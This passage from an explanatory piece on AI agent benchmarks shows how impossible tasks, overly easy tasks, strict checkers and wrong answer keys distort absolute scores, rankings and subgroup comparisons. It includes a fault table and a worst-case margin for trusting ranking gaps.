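Comparing several agents doesn't fully solve the problem. If 15% of the Chinese tasks and none of the English ones are impossible, an agent that would otherwise score 90% in Chinese loses 13.5 points, and one that would score 40% loses six. The stronger agent seems to have more trouble with Chinese, although both have lost the same proportion of their successes. The Chinese tasks still rank the two agents correctly.

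### Which uses tolerate which faults

| Fault | Absolute score | Ranking of agents | Comparison between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks, spread evenly | Too low | Usually survives, with smaller gaps | Usually survives, with smaller gaps |
| Impossible tasks, mostly in one language or tier | Too low | Usually survives | Can show a gap that doesn't exist |
| Tasks that are too easy | Too high | Survives until most agents score near 100% | Misleading if one group is easier |
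| Checker that rejects unusual solutions | Too low | Can change | Misleading if one group has more of them |
| Wrong keys that the generator would repeat | Too high for the generator, often too low for others | Can favor the generator | Misleading if one group has more wrong keys |

The formula for the observed gap also provides a safety margin for rankings. Even if A passes every faulty task and B fails them all, the faults add at most K to A's lead. If 10% of the tasks are faulty and A leads by more than ten points, A must also be better on the sound tasks, apart from chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, the lead would have to exceed about 30 points. These thresholds assume the worst case, and smaller leads are often real, but developers who rely on a smaller lead need evidence that the faulty tasks affect both agents equally.
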